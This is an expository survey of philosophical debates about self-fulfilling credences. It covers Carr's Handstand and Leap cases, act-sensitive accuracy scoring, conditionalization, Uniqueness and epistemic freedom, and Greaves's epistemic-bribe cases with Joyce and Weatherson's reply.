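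A simple version for Arrogance shows how this works. The man's credence that he is arrogant must equal 1 minus the credence he expects, on average, to end up with. If it is 0.3, his expected final credence is 0.7. The causal formula recommends 0.3, and he moves a quarter of his confidence to adopting that credence, rather than becoming certain that he will adopt it. His expected final credence falls to 0.6, so his credence that he is arrogant rises to 0.4, which the formula now recommends. Moving a quarter of his confidence to 0.4 changes the two values to 0.55 and 0.45, and the next step changes them to 0.525 and 0.475, with both approaching 0.5.

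There is no other equilibrium. By strict propriety, the only credence that can look best to him is his current credence that he is arrogant, x. At equilibrium he must be certain that he will adopt x. Given that certainty, his credence that he is arrogant is 1 − x, so x = 1 − x and x = 0.5.

In this example, giving up his starting credence of 0.3 doesn't discard any evidence that still matters once he knows what he believes. That credence only reflected a guess that he would end up thinking himself fairly arrogant, and the guess becomes obsolete as he works out what he will actually think.

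James Joyce reaches the same answer using a test rather than a process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he combines causal decision theory with Richard Jeffrey's ratifiability condition, which roughly requires that an option still look best once you are sure you will take it. In Arrogance, only a credence of 0.5 meets this condition. Pettigrew also applies causal decision theory to accuracy, but without the ratifiability condition.

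Neither repair changes anything in Leap. For each credence, the causal formula already uses the chance of success that the credence would produce, and Bob's expectations about what he will believe don't affect that chance. Certainty of success and certainty of failure are still the best options, and each remains among the best when he is sure he will adopt it.

### Handstand as a test of updating

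Carr uses the Handstand case to turn the question of which credence to adopt into a question about how to update on new evidence. At first you don't know that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do one, and then the yoga teacher tells you.

Before the lesson, your credence in success given this information was 0.5. Conditionalization therefore requires you to have a credence of 0.5 afterwards.

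To apply the causal formula, Carr simplifies by considering only the credences 1, 0.5 and 0. You know what would happen if you were certain, so the only open question is what would happen at 0.5. That leaves two dependency hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | If you adopt 1 | If you adopt 0.5 | If you adopt 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would succeed at 0.5 | success, penalty 0 | success, penalty 0.25 | failure, penalty 0 |
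| You would fail at 0.5 | success, penalty 0 | failure, penalty 0.25 | failure, penalty 0 |

A credence of 0.5 has a higher penalty than a credence of 0 or 1 under both hypotheses, so the weights don't matter. The evidential formula gives the same result. Success is certain given that you adopt 1, and failure is certain given that you adopt 0, so both credences have an expected penalty of zero. Given that you adopt 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 whether or not you succeed. The result holds for the Brier penalty and for any other measure that gives the best score to credence 1 in a truth or credence 0 in a falsehood, and a worse score to everything in between.

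Both act-sensitive rules therefore require a credence of 0 or 1, while conditionalization requires 0.5. The same conflict arises for every prior conditional credence strictly between 0 and 1. If yours were 0.3, conditionalization would require 0.3, and the act-sensitive rules would still require 0 or 1. Only someone already certain of success or failure, given what the teacher says, can satisfy both conditionalization and the act-sensitive rules.

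Carr's formal point doesn't require 0.5 to be a reasonable prior, because the theorem about conditionalization covers every probabilistic prior. Someone could try to keep both conditionalization and the act-sensitive rules by declaring the intermediate priors irrational, but this would give up the theorem's generality. It would also depend on whether uncertainty in Handstand is a mistake, which is a separate question.

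Given the teacher's information, your prior credence in success should equal the credence you expect, on average, to adopt. A prior of 0.5 could therefore mean that you expect to be unsure of yourself, with a credence of 0.5, or that you think you are equally likely to become certain of success or certain of failure. Conditionalization treats these two outlooks alike, even though you expect a penalty of 0.25 in the first and zero in the second.

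### The premise that fails

The act-insensitive formula favors conditionalization in Handstand. With weights of 0.5 on success and failure, a credence of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while certainty in either direction has an expected penalty of 0.5. So the theorem is mathematically correct. Schoenfield locates the problem by separating two steps in the argument.

One step is the formal result that, with a strictly proper measure, the conditional probabilities give the weighted sum its best possible value. This result also holds in Handstand. The other step is the claim that the sum is the expected accuracy of following the rule, meaning how accurate the person expects to be if she follows it.

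That second claim is false in Handstand. Consider the rule that tells you to become certain of success when you hear the teacher's information. In the cell where you hear it, the theorem's calculation is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The 1 is the penalty for being certain of success and then failing, but the teacher has told you that this can't happen. If you follow the rule, you will succeed and your penalty will be zero. The 0.5 weight on failure is your present credence that you will fail, not your credence that you would fail if you followed the rule.

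Act-state independence is therefore the false premise, since your probability of failing depends on which rule you follow. We can keep the other premises by supposing that the teacher's possible announcements form a partition, that you will learn whichever one is true, and that the rule assigns one probability function to each.

Carr argues that if you are certain of a quantity's value, your expected value for it should be that value. You know that the penalty for certainty of success will be zero if you adopt it, but the act-insensitive formula gives 0.5. So the formula can't be giving the expected penalty of a credence you would actually hold. Carr suggests that it evaluates the credence as an abstract mathematical object, by comparing it with the truth even in states where nobody has it. In the barometer example, the formula's result equaled the expected penalty of holding the credence,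 so there was no need to distinguish them.

In the barometer case, the theorem gives a person good reason to expect accurate credences from conditionalizing, as Greaves and Wallace intended. In Handstand, it shows only that conditionalizing scores best on the act-insensitive formula. A person who cares about how accurate she will be needs a further reason to care about that score.

We could also say that strict propriety fails, if we define it by the act-sensitive formulas. Carr shows that no measure of accuracy would then be strictly proper in the intended sense. On the causal formula, someone with a credence of 0.5 in Handstand expects other credences to be more accurate, whatever the measure. On the evidential formula, a person who is certain what her credence is gives probability zero to having any other, so the probability of a state given that she adopts another credence is undefined.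 Her own credence then comes out best only because no alternative can be evaluated. Whether we say that propriety or independence fails, we are describing the same gap in the argument.

Dominance arguments face the same problem as arguments from expected accuracy. Pettigrew and Briggs compare penalties state by state, so they don't have to choose weights, but they still have to choose the states. If the states are success and failure, certainty of success doesn't dominate a credence of 0.5, because it has a penalty of 1 in failure. If the states are the two dependency hypotheses in the table, it does. A dominance argument for conditionalization needs success and failure as its states, so it too counts a combination of certainty and failure that you know won't occur.

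The independence premise can be false even without an unusual yoga teacher. Suppose you give a probability of 0.5 to having a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow morning. Whatever credence in rain you turn out to have, you could also be correctly certain of what it is, and that certainty would have a penalty of zero. But the act-insensitive formula gives an expected penalty of 0.5 to certainty that your credence will be 0.7, 0.5 to certainty that it won't be, and only 0.25 to remaining unsure. Carr points out that the dependence here is logical, because your credence in rain determines whether your belief about that credence is true. So anyone who has credences about her own future credences will have some to which the independence premise doesn't apply.

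## Which credence is rational when any credence would be borne out

In Leap, Bob's chance of getting across the chasm equals his credence that he will, so he will never find that the two differ. It therefore isn't obvious what could make one credence more rational for him than another, and philosophers have given three answers.

One answer is that Bob should be certain either that he will get across or that he will fall. Both act-sensitive formulas recommend this. Carr quotes Hilary Greaves on the intuition behind it, that only extreme credences are sure to match the truth perfectly. Another answer is that Bob may have any credence, because each one matches the chance it produces. Carr's own answer is that Bob should have whatever credence his evidence already supported. If he was 0.5 sure of getting across on the supposition that his chance would equal his credence, he should be 0.5 sure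 once he learns that it will. Conditionalization also requires this.

Suppose Bob is 0.5 sure of getting across and then becomes 0.9 sure without learning anything new. If accuracy is all that matters, he has improved, because his expected Brier penalty has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09. He should, however, have gone to 1. If every credence is rational in this case, neither his old credence nor his new one was wrong. On Carr's view the change was a mistake, even though his new credence matches his chance of getting across.

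### Carr's arguments for staying unsure

In Carr's Handstand case, your yoga teacher tells you that your chance of success will equal your credence that you will succeed. If only accuracy mattered, you would have to become certain one way or the other. Carr gives three arguments that your evidence can support a credence in between.

You might have good evidence that you will be unsure in this situation. Perhaps you have always been unsure in similar situations, or neuroscientists have scanned your brain and tell you that you will be. If your credence is going to be 0.5, your chance of success is going to be 0.5 too. Carr thinks it would be surprising if rationality required you to ignore ordinary evidence such as self-observation and expert testimony.

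Someone who favours certainty could reply that the scan merely predicts that you will be irrational. A scan might also predict that you will be overconfident about tomorrow's rain, and this wouldn't make the overconfidence rational. But your evidence would still support a lower credence in rain, because that scan isn't evidence about the weather, whereas the scan in Handstand is evidence about the handstand. Dismissing it requires assuming that being unsure is irrational, which is the point in dispute. I think this is the best of Carr's arguments, although it helps only people who have such evidence about themselves. As Marxen observed, Bob has no track record to go on.

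The next argument is that the teacher's information gives you no more reason to expect success than failure. Many people find it natural to respond with a credence of 0.5. Carr claims only that this response is permissible.

If a coin has either two heads or two tails and you don't know which, you know that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. One of the extreme credences must therefore be perfectly accurate, yet 0.5 is plainly a reasonable credence in heads. But you are unsure about the coin because you can't tell which extreme is accurate, whereas in Handstand either would be accurate if you adopted it. A defender of certainty can therefore say that being unsure is the best you can do with the coin but not with the handstand. The argument from symmetry also supports only a credence of 0.5, so it can't be used to defend a credence of 0.3, which Carr's view also allows if that was your prior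 credence given the teacher's information.

Finally, Carr argues that it would be strange for one body of evidence to support a hypothesis both to degree 1 and to degree 0 but to no degree in between.

Gaps like this can occur. The proposition "my credence in this proposition is above 0.5" has fixed points only at 0 and 1, so a person who knows her credence in it can't rationally have one in between. In Handstand every credence is a fixed point, and a person with a credence of 0.7 has no reason to revise it. So Carr's complaint is fair in Handstand, though it wouldn't be fair against every gap.

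A defender of certainty might also drop the claim that the evidence supports extreme credences, and say that they are rational simply because they are accurate. But this would mean accepting Carr's main conclusion that believing what your evidence supports and believing what would be most accurate are different aims.

Carr cites Selim Berker's example of a patient whose belief that she will recover would make her recover, although she has evidence that 80 per cent of people with her illness don't recover. Intuitively, she isn't required to believe that she will recover. The example shows that accuracy alone doesn't make a belief rational. The example is less relevant to Handstand because, as Willard-Kyle points out in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, Berker restricts his argument to people who don't know that their beliefs are self-fulfilling. In Handstand, the teacher has told you,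 so you know.

### Scoring credences by the chance

The view that Bob may have any credence follows from a simple change to the scoring. Carr considers measuring how far a credence is from the chance, instead of how far it is from the truth. The act-sensitive Brier penalty for a credence q was

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

Scoring a credence by its closeness to the chance keeps the first term and drops the second, which measures unpredictability. In Leap, f(q) = q, so the first term is zero for every credence and they all tie. Those who say only 0 or 1 is rational and those who say any credence is rational therefore disagree about whether a believer should get credit for making the outcome more predictable.

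The new score has an advantage when confidence has a weaker effect. For a jumper whose response function is f(q) = (1 − b)/2 + bq, the squared distance from the chance is

(1 − b)² × (q − 0.5)²

The new score is smallest at a credence of 0.5 for every b below 1, so it never favours certainty of success. The Brier penalty did favour it with b = 0.8, although the jumper could work out that her chance would be only 0.9 if she were certain.

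One of Carr's two objections is that scoring credences by the chance still doesn't support conditionalization. In Handstand, scoring this way lets you move your credence from 0.5 to 0.9 without any evidence for the change. The objection won't worry someone who doubts that you should conditionalize in such cases.

The other objection is Carr's 0.79 case, in which every credence in H except 0.79 differs from the chance of H by 0.5. The new score therefore requires a credence of 0.79, whether or not your evidence supports H to that degree. It's hard to see how your evidence could, since the number is arbitrary.

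The objection applies just as much to scoring by the truth. A credence of 0.79 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17. Every other credence has a penalty of at least 0.25, from its distance to the chance alone. Carr's case is therefore a problem for any score that takes account of what adopting a credence would bring about:

| Case | Lowest act-sensitive Brier penalty | Closest to the chance | Conditionalization |
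|---|---|---|---|
| Leap, Handstand | 0 or 1 | any credence | prior credence given f |
| Strong help (b = 0.8) | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | prior credence given f |
| Carr's 0.79 case | 0.79 | 0.79 | prior credence given f |

The 0.79 case is also awkward for Carr's answer. Suppose your prior credence in H, given this information, was 0.6, and you conditionalize. If you then notice that your credence is 0.6, you can infer that the chance of H is 0.1, since it can't be 1.1. So you can keep the credence your evidence supported only as long as you don't notice that you have it, whereas in Handstand you can keep it even after noticing.

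### Carr's dilemma

Carr concludes that the accuracy argument for conditionalization faces a dilemma. If we evaluate credences with act-sensitive rules, which score a credence by how accurate you would be if you adopted it, we keep the attractive idea that rational belief aims at the truth. But we have to give up conditionalization, because it conflicts with these rules in Handstand. Act-insensitive rules agree with conditionalization, but they score a credence even at worlds where nobody has it, and it is hard to see why those worlds should matter if you care about how accurate your own beliefs are.

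Greaves and the philosopher Michael Caie respond by giving up the act-insensitive rules, though Carr notes that Greaves's position is more complicated than Caie's. Carr keeps the rules and instead gives up the claim that rationality is a matter of pursuing accuracy.

This is a considerable drawback, because the people who developed the accuracy argument used that claim to justify it. Greaves and Wallace wrote that epistemic rationality consists in taking steps that one can reasonably expect to have epistemically good outcomes. Allan Gibbard wrote that it is as if a rational person chose her credences purely for the sake of truth. Carr points out that both remarks support the act-sensitive rules.

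Something other than the pursuit of accuracy might justify the act-insensitive rules. Carr mentions a proposal by Rachael Briggs about bets, on which a bet on a proposition "wins" if the proposition is true, whether or not anybody places the bet. Similarly, a credence could do well or badly in a world where nobody has it. This explains how a credence can be scored in such a world, but it gives a believer no more reason to care about the score than a gambler has to care about bets she didn't place.

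Konek and Levinstein hold that a state of mind is good if it fits the world as it is, and that view would give her a reason to care. But it is unclear how to apply their view in Leap, because Bob's chance isn't settled until his state of mind is.

Several philosophers suggested to Carr that act-insensitive dominance arguments can be defended by appeal to logic. Such an argument rules out a credence only if some rival is more accurate in every logically possible world. The demand to avoid such credences is so weak that rejecting it may look like rejecting logic. Handstand doesn't threaten the argument, because it is logically possible to be certain of success and fail, even if the teacher has told you that this won't happen. Carr replies that the accuracy of beliefs about one's own beliefs depends on those beliefs by logic alone, so the defence can't explain why we should ignore dependence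 in those cases.

### Being unsure what one believes

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 in rain. If she is certain that her credence is 0.7, there is no penalty, but if she is only 0.9 sure of this, the penalty is 0.01. Being certain needn't make any of her other credences less accurate. The same is true of any credence she could have, so the act-sensitive rules always require her to be certain what her credences are. Carr calls this requirement transparency.

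Carr objects that we could learn from psychology, an empirical subject, that people sometimes misjudge their own states of mind. If a good psychologist told the woman that people like her are wrong about their own credences one time in ten, it would be sensible for her to have a credence of 0.9 that she is right about hers. The act-sensitive rules would still require her to be certain. They would also rule out subjective Bayesianism, which permits any probability function as a starting point before one has evidence.

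A defender of these rules could perhaps say that certainty isn't always available. Nobody blames the friend in the salamander example for failing to follow the omniscient rule, and a person who can't tell whether her credence is 0.7 or 0.6 can't be expected to pair each credence with the right belief about it. This would excuse the woman for being unsure. But Carr makes the stronger claim that if the psychologist is reliable, the woman's evidence supports doubt, so she doesn't need an excuse for it.

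The act-insensitive rules allow such doubt, but they also allow you to be certain both that it is raining and that you don't believe it is. Carr calls these Moore credences, after G. E. Moore's observation that it is absurd to assert "it is raining but I don't believe it is". Someone whose prior gives probability 1 to both claims will expect to do best, on the act-insensitive formula, by keeping these credences. Carr finds this surprising, and it is especially awkward for James Joyce, who had appealed to Moore's paradox in arguing that rational credences should expect themselves to be the most accurate. Neither kind of rule by itself both allows ordinary doubt and forbids Moore credences. To do both, we would need a further requirement that beliefs about one's own mind fit the evidence about it.

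In a later paper, *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) considers a person who knows her credences but doubts that they are rational. In the example, Jane has responded perfectly to her evidence. A reliable friend then tells her that her tea almost certainly contained agnosticillin, an imaginary drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence without their noticing. The friend is wrong, but Jane should still be unsure whether her credence is rational. Carr argues that existing accuracy theories can't easily allow this, because they assume that an ideally rational person knows which rules are correct, and she could use those rules to work out which credences are rational. Carr traces part of the problem to hidden act-sensitivity in how these theories describe the options for updating, and suggests that an entirely act-insensitive version could leave room for some doubts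 like Jane's.

### Whether evidence can permit opposite beliefs

If Bob can rationally be certain of either success or failure, the same evidence permits opposite beliefs. This matters to the debate about the Uniqueness thesis. In the version that Ross (2021) defends in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, people with the same total evidence can't all be ideally rational if they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Philosophers who reject the thesis are called permissivists.

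Permissivists often point to jurors who hear the same case and disagree. Ross replies that real jurors bring different background knowledge to court. Even if they didn't, both sides could be fairly reasonable without both being ideally rational, because one side could have made a subtle mistake about what the evidence supports.

Self-fulfilling beliefs are harder to explain away, because nobody has to make a mistake. Matthew Kopec used them against Uniqueness in 2015, and Ross quotes an example that Kopec later published with Michael Titelbaum. In it, God convinces you that she is omnipotent and can read your mind. She says she will make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe that it will rain, and keep it dry if you believe that it won't, but she doesn't say what she will do if you suspend judgment. Either belief would certainly be true, so it seems that you may hold either.

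Ross concedes that this is a counterexample and restricts Uniqueness to attitudes whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether one comes to have them. Ross thinks this gives up little, because people accept Uniqueness mainly to avoid making rational belief arbitrary, and the Canberra example doesn't involve the kind of arbitrariness that worries them. The example also doesn't vindicate the jurors. This is a fair defence of Uniqueness as a claim about ordinary disagreement, but the exception extends beyond the bargain with God to beliefs about one's own state of mind and perhaps many beliefs about what one will do. The restricted thesis also has no bearing on which credence Bob should have.

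A more stubborn defender of Uniqueness might say that you should suspend judgment about Canberra, because you have no more reason to expect rain than a dry day. Drake (2017), in *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*, argues against this. Philosophers often support Uniqueness by saying that truth is important to epistemic rationality. But the more important truth is, the harder it is to explain why you should suspend judgment when you could have a belief that is certain to be true.

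Raleigh, in *Another Argument against Uniqueness*, states the principle behind such arguments. If you know that a belief would be true once you held it, you may rationally hold it, as long as you have no evidence that this knowledge is a bad basis for belief. Raleigh applies the principle to an android that has just been switched on for the first time. All the android's beliefs are innate, and it knows this, so it may rationally disbelieve that it has any non-innate beliefs. It also knows that if it now formed a new belief that it has a non-innate belief, the new belief would be true. By the principle, it may rationally believe this too. Raleigh uses the android rather than a mind reader who changes the world to fit a belief because the mind reader might take a moment to act, and the belief would be false until then. Such a delay doesn't matter in the Canberra example, where the belief is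 about the next day.

The Canberra example doesn't settle whether a person may be unsure, but Raleigh's version of the principle for credences does. You may have a credence of n in a proposition if you know that its probability would then be n, but not if you know that its probability would then be something else. Together these conditions permit only the known fixed points. In Leap they permit every credence, including 0.5. When confidence helps only somewhat, they permit only 0.5, and in Carr's strange case only 0.79.

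Raleigh defends the permissive half by appealing to the prohibitive half. Even if your evidence strongly supports the claim that it is raining but you don't believe it is, you shouldn't believe that claim, because you know that believing it would make it false. Hardly anyone would deny this, and it shows that whether you should have a belief can depend on what would be true if you had it.

It doesn't follow that knowing a belief would be true is enough to justify it. Even if a belief also needs support from evidence you have beforehand, the fact that it would be false can still rule it out. Reaber's argument for fixed points has the same limit. It identifies the credences that Bob would have to revise once he noticed them, and in Leap there are none. It doesn't show that he has good reason to adopt any of the others.

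Willard-Kyle denies that a guarantee of truth is always enough to make a belief permissible. Descartes relied on something like that principle when he argued that he could safely believe "I exist", since nobody can believe it falsely. But Willard-Kyle argues that some beliefs about one's own beliefs are guaranteed to be true and would still make one's overall state of mind worse, because they would undermine other beliefs. If this argument is right, it refutes the general principle, but it doesn't change the verdict on simple examples. Willard-Kyle agrees that a person may believe either "heads" or "tails" when a friendly demon has promised to make the coin land as she believes.

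### Epistemic freedom

In his 1989 paper "Epistemic Freedom", David Velleman argued that people are in Bob's position whenever they decide what to do. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, explains that for Velleman an intention is a self-fulfilling belief that you will do something as a result of having that very belief. If you are wondering whether to go out tonight, for example, you will go out if you conclude that you will, and stay in if you conclude that you will stay in. Either conclusion would be correct if you reached it, although they can't both be true. Willard-Kyle quotes Velleman asking why rules meant to help us reach the truth would forbid a belief that would be true. Cormik and Edelszten (2023) find the same idea in Rik Peels, who holds that knowing that a belief is self-fulfilling can justify it in advance as well as afterwards.

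Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, replies that Velleman conflates two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Suppose a billionaire promises to pay you a million dollars as soon as you are convinced that you will become a millionaire. You can show that this belief would be true if you formed it, but you can't yet show that you will become a millionaire, because that depends on what you end up believing. If forming a belief means settling whether the proposition is true, the offer doesn't help you settle it.

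Antill adds that Velleman's permissivism is unusually radical. Most permissivists say that people with different standards for weighing evidence may reach different conclusions. On Velleman's view, a person applying a single standard on a single occasion may either believe or disbelieve a proposition.

This is close to Carr's distinction between supporting evidence and accuracy, and it is equally convincing about the billionaire but less so about decisions. Someone deciding what to do tonight can't wait for evidence of what she will do, because there may be none until she decides. One could reply that intentions aren't beliefs, but then Velleman's best examples are no longer examples of belief. A middle position is that the evidence settles where a person starts but not where she ends up. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, examine a view on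 which you should first adopt the attitude your evidence supports, then immediately change it for a stable one. They find serious drawbacks, since anyone willing to require attitudes that a person must drop at once might as well keep the simpler rule of following the evidence.

An earlier proposal by Antill deals better with decisions. In a dissertation, Antill (2016) argued that when a belief is self-fulfilling, you should believe whatever would be best if it were true, and that reasons to think an outcome good can then also be reasons to think it will happen. If going out would be more enjoyable than staying in, that is a reason to believe you will go out. The proposal also has sensible implications for Marxen's toothbrush, which you would throw away if you were convinced you would never use it again. It implies that Bob should expect to get across, as James told his climber to do. Antill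 admits that this looks like wishful thinking. The proposal also doesn't settle what to believe about the demon's coin if you don't care how it lands.

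## Gaining accuracy by believing against the evidence

In Leap and Handstand, a credence affects only the truth of the proposition it is about. But a credence in one proposition can also affect how accurate a person is about others. Hilary Greaves devised two such cases, in which someone can be right about many things by being wrong about one thing she plainly knows. These cases are harder for the act-sensitive formulas than Leap is, because nearly everyone agrees on which belief the evidence supports.

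### Embezzlement

In Greaves's Embezzlement case, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has been embezzling money. The colleague has predicted how confident she will be of his guilt, and he has had an opportunity to tamper with some informative files. If he predicted a credence of x, he scrambled the files with chance x, replacing each statement with its negation if a fair coin landed heads. Charlie has now read the files, which contain n statements. Every statement is true if he left the files alone, but each has only an even chance of being true if he scrambled them.

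Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that his predictions are always right. If Charlie's credence in his guilt is x, each statement is true with probability 1 − x/2. Her best credence in each statement is then also 1 − x/2, which has an expected Brier penalty of (1 − x/2)(x/2). Adding the penalty for her credence in his guilt gives the total under the evidential formula:

(1 − x)² + n(1 − x/2)(x/2)
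= 1 + (n/4 − 1)(2x − x²)

The term 2x − x² rises from 0 to 1 as x does. The best credence therefore depends on whether n/4 − 1 is positive or negative:

| Credence in guilt | 2 statements | 4 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Charlie is certain of his guilt, she loses a quarter of a point for each statement, because she then has to be unsure of them all. She loses only one point in total if she is certain of his innocence, however many statements there are. With more than four statements, she therefore scores best on the evidential formula by being certain that a man she knows to be guilty is innocent.

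The causal formula doesn't recommend this, because the colleague has already either scrambled the files or left them alone. If Charlie's credence that he scrambled them is s, her expected penalty is

(1 − x)² + n(1 − s/2)(s/2)

Only the first term contains x, and it is smallest when x is 1. The advice is also stable, unlike the causal advice in Arrogance. Once Charlie is sure that she will be certain of his guilt, she infers that he scrambled the files and lowers her credence in each statement to 0.5. She still does best to be certain that he is guilty, because doubting his guilt would be evidence that he hadn't scrambled the files but wouldn't unscramble them.

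### Imps

Greaves's Imps case is a counterexample to the view that we should pursue accuracy causally. Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. More children are in a nearby summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, the chance that each of them will come out to play is 1 − x/2. So each has an even chance of coming out if she is certain that there is a child in front of her, and they will all come out if she is certain that there is no child there.

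Greaves leaves the number of children open and then works with ten. The chances are the same as in Embezzlement, so the penalties are too. Emily's expected total penalty is 2.5 if she believes what she sees and 1 if she is certain that there is no child there. This time the causal and evidential formulas give the same result, because her credence affects what the other children do. Denial is the better option whenever there are more than four children.

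Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe. Emily's reward is harder to dismiss as merely practical than the billionaire's million dollars, because it consists of accurate credences. Under the act-insensitive formula, she should refuse, because the formula gives weight only to states in which the child is there.

### Whether one belief can pay for another

Epistemic consequentialism is, roughly, the view that what a person should believe depends on which beliefs have the best results for accuracy or some other epistemic good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* mentions that something like a trade-off looks harmless when philosophers of science try to explain how science as a whole could do well even if individual scientists were irrational. It is less clear that one person may trade her own beliefs against each other in this way.

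Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that she may not. Consequentialist theories in ethics almost always allow a loss in one place for a larger gain elsewhere, which is why critics ask whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five others. If theories of belief had the same structure, a false belief could be justified by the true beliefs it led to. Berker thinks even the most committed advocates of such theories don't accept all of these trade-offs. Consequentialists in ethics have ways of forbidding some trade-offs, but he argues that these either don't carry over to belief or fail to forbid the trade-offs that nearly everyone rejects.

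His general principle is that when we assess a belief in one proposition, it doesn't matter whether the belief promotes true beliefs about other propositions. This is the "separateness of propositions" in his title, a phrase that echoes the complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. The principle is plausible in ordinary cases. A student who overestimates her talent for chemistry may work harder and form many true beliefs about acids as a result. We might be glad that she overestimates herself, but those true beliefs are no evidence that she is talented.

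Carr notes that Berker was mainly attacking theories such as reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. The objection applies at least as well to the act-sensitive formulas, under which Emily's ten good credences can outweigh one bad one.

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply that Berker's principle rules out too much. They imagine two weather forecasters, Ankita and Bojan. Bojan finds the evidence about next week patchy, so he has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. Ankita points out that with 0.5 in each, his average Brier penalty would fall from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not it rains. But one of his credences would become less accurate. If it rains, for instance, his credence that it won't will have risen from 0.4 to 0.5. By Berker's principle, Bojan could refuse to make one credence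 less accurate for the sake of the other. Joyce and Weatherson think that Ankita's advice is plainly sound. They also suspect that every argument for having probabilistic credences would fail if Berker were right.

A defender of Berker could agree that Bojan should change his credences but deny that the gain in total accuracy is the reason. They would then have to give up the accuracy argument for probabilistic credences, which Berker may not mind.

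The accuracy argument for conditionalization is less vulnerable to this problem. It adds up the penalties for many propositions, but its weights are fixed, so with the Brier penalty each credence can be judged separately. Minimizing the total therefore never requires accepting a worse expected penalty on one proposition to get a better one on another. The bribe arises only because Emily's credence about one child changes the chances for the others.

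### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson also argue that the bribe doesn't improve Emily's accuracy. Greaves counts eleven propositions, one for each child. Over these, the bribe lowers the average penalty from 10/44, or about 0.23, to 1/11, or about 0.09. But Emily also has credences in combinations of the eleven, and the bribe makes some of those less accurate. One is her credence that the child on the grass is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If she refuses the bribe, her credence in this proposition is 0.5 and so is its chance. If she accepts, it is certain to be true and she is certain that it is false.

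Her credences in some other combinations become more accurate. For example, her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out rises from 0.25 to 1, and both do come out. To find the overall effect, Joyce and Weatherson score her credences in the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible states, each specifying which of the eleven children are on the grass.

If Emily refuses the bribe, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 states in which the child in front of her is there. One of them is true, and her total penalty is

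1023 × (1/1024)² + (1023/1024)²
= 1023/1024

If she accepts, she is certain of a false state. She gets a penalty of 1 for that state and another 1 for the true state, which she has ruled out, so her total is 2, slightly more than twice the penalty for refusing. Adding children doesn't make accepting the better option. With n of them in the summerhouse, the penalty for refusing is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always below 1, and the penalty for accepting is still 2.

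The result of the comparison is the same if we score every proposition that can be built from the states. The average penalty is about 0.25 if she refuses and 0.5, the worst possible average for probabilistic credences, if she accepts. After accepting, she is certain of one state while another is true. Exactly half of all the propositions have different truth values in those two states, so she is completely wrong about that half and completely right about the rest.

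Joyce and Weatherson prove the result for squared error and every other proper scoring rule that meets three mild conditions: more confidence in a truth must improve the score, only the credence and the truth value may affect the score, and a credence in a proposition must score the same as the corresponding credence in its negation.

They defend the wider count with another story about the forecasters. Ankita is sure that one short storm will pass through next week, with a 75 per cent chance of it coming on Wednesday and 25 per cent on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Meteorologists commonly score forecasts day by day, which gives Bojan a penalty of 1 and Ankita a larger one of 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Yet only Ankita was right about whether there would be a storm. If we also score the proposition that there will be no storm, Bojan's total rises to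 2 and Ankita's stays at 1.125.

This is a good reason not to pick out a few propositions and ignore the rest, but it doesn't show that all propositions matter equally. Emily might reasonably care more about whether a particular child comes out than about some disjunction of nine hundred states. Joyce and Weatherson say that her interests could give her a practical reason to favour the propositions that stand out, but never an epistemic one. Changing the measure of accuracy doesn't remove the general problem, because, as Konek and Levinstein note, one can construct a case for any measure in which taking a bribe gives the best score.

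### Smaller bribes

Joyce and Weatherson note that their proof covers a person who would have to become certain of a fully specific falsehood, but not someone who only has to lower a credence from 0.5 to 0.25. They suspect that believers can often gain accuracy by departing from their evidence through changes like the latter.

In fact, Greaves's own case already contains a smaller bribe that their measure favours. Emily doesn't have to choose between certainty and total denial, because every credence x has its own effect on the children. The total penalty for credences over the states is the sum of their squares, minus twice the credence in the true state, plus 1. If her credences about the summerhouse children match their chances, the expected total is

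1 + a¹⁰(2x² − 4x + 1), where a = (1 − x/2)² + (x/2)²

| Credence that there is a child in front of her | Total over 11 propositions | Total over 2,048 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.9990 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.9955 |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.9941 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

Under the wider count, Emily should not deny that the child is there. But a credence of about 0.4 has the lowest penalty among these options, so she should still doubt what she can plainly see. The differences in penalty are tiny, but they matter if she is required to minimize it. Anyone who found the original verdict absurd will probably find this one absurd too.

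Joyce and Weatherson give their own example, in which the sacrifice in accuracy is even smaller. Ankita has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions and knows that these are the chances. If she raises her first credence to 0.91, the chance of the second proposition will become 1, and she can be certain of it. Her expected penalty rises by 0.0001 on the first proposition and falls by 0.25 on the second.

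They don't offer a full reply to this case. They doubt that anyone could accept such a bribe, and they think the intuition against accepting it is weaker than the intuition about Emily. They also say they want to defend having accurate credences now, not causing oneself to have them later. On their view, having the right credences constitutes being accurate, whereas exercise and medicine are worth having for their effects.

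This distinction excludes giving up true beliefs now to gain better ones later, but it is less clear that it excludes the bribes. If Emily is certain that the summerhouse children will come out, and they do, then her credence was accurate from the moment she had it, even though she had to wait a minute to see them.

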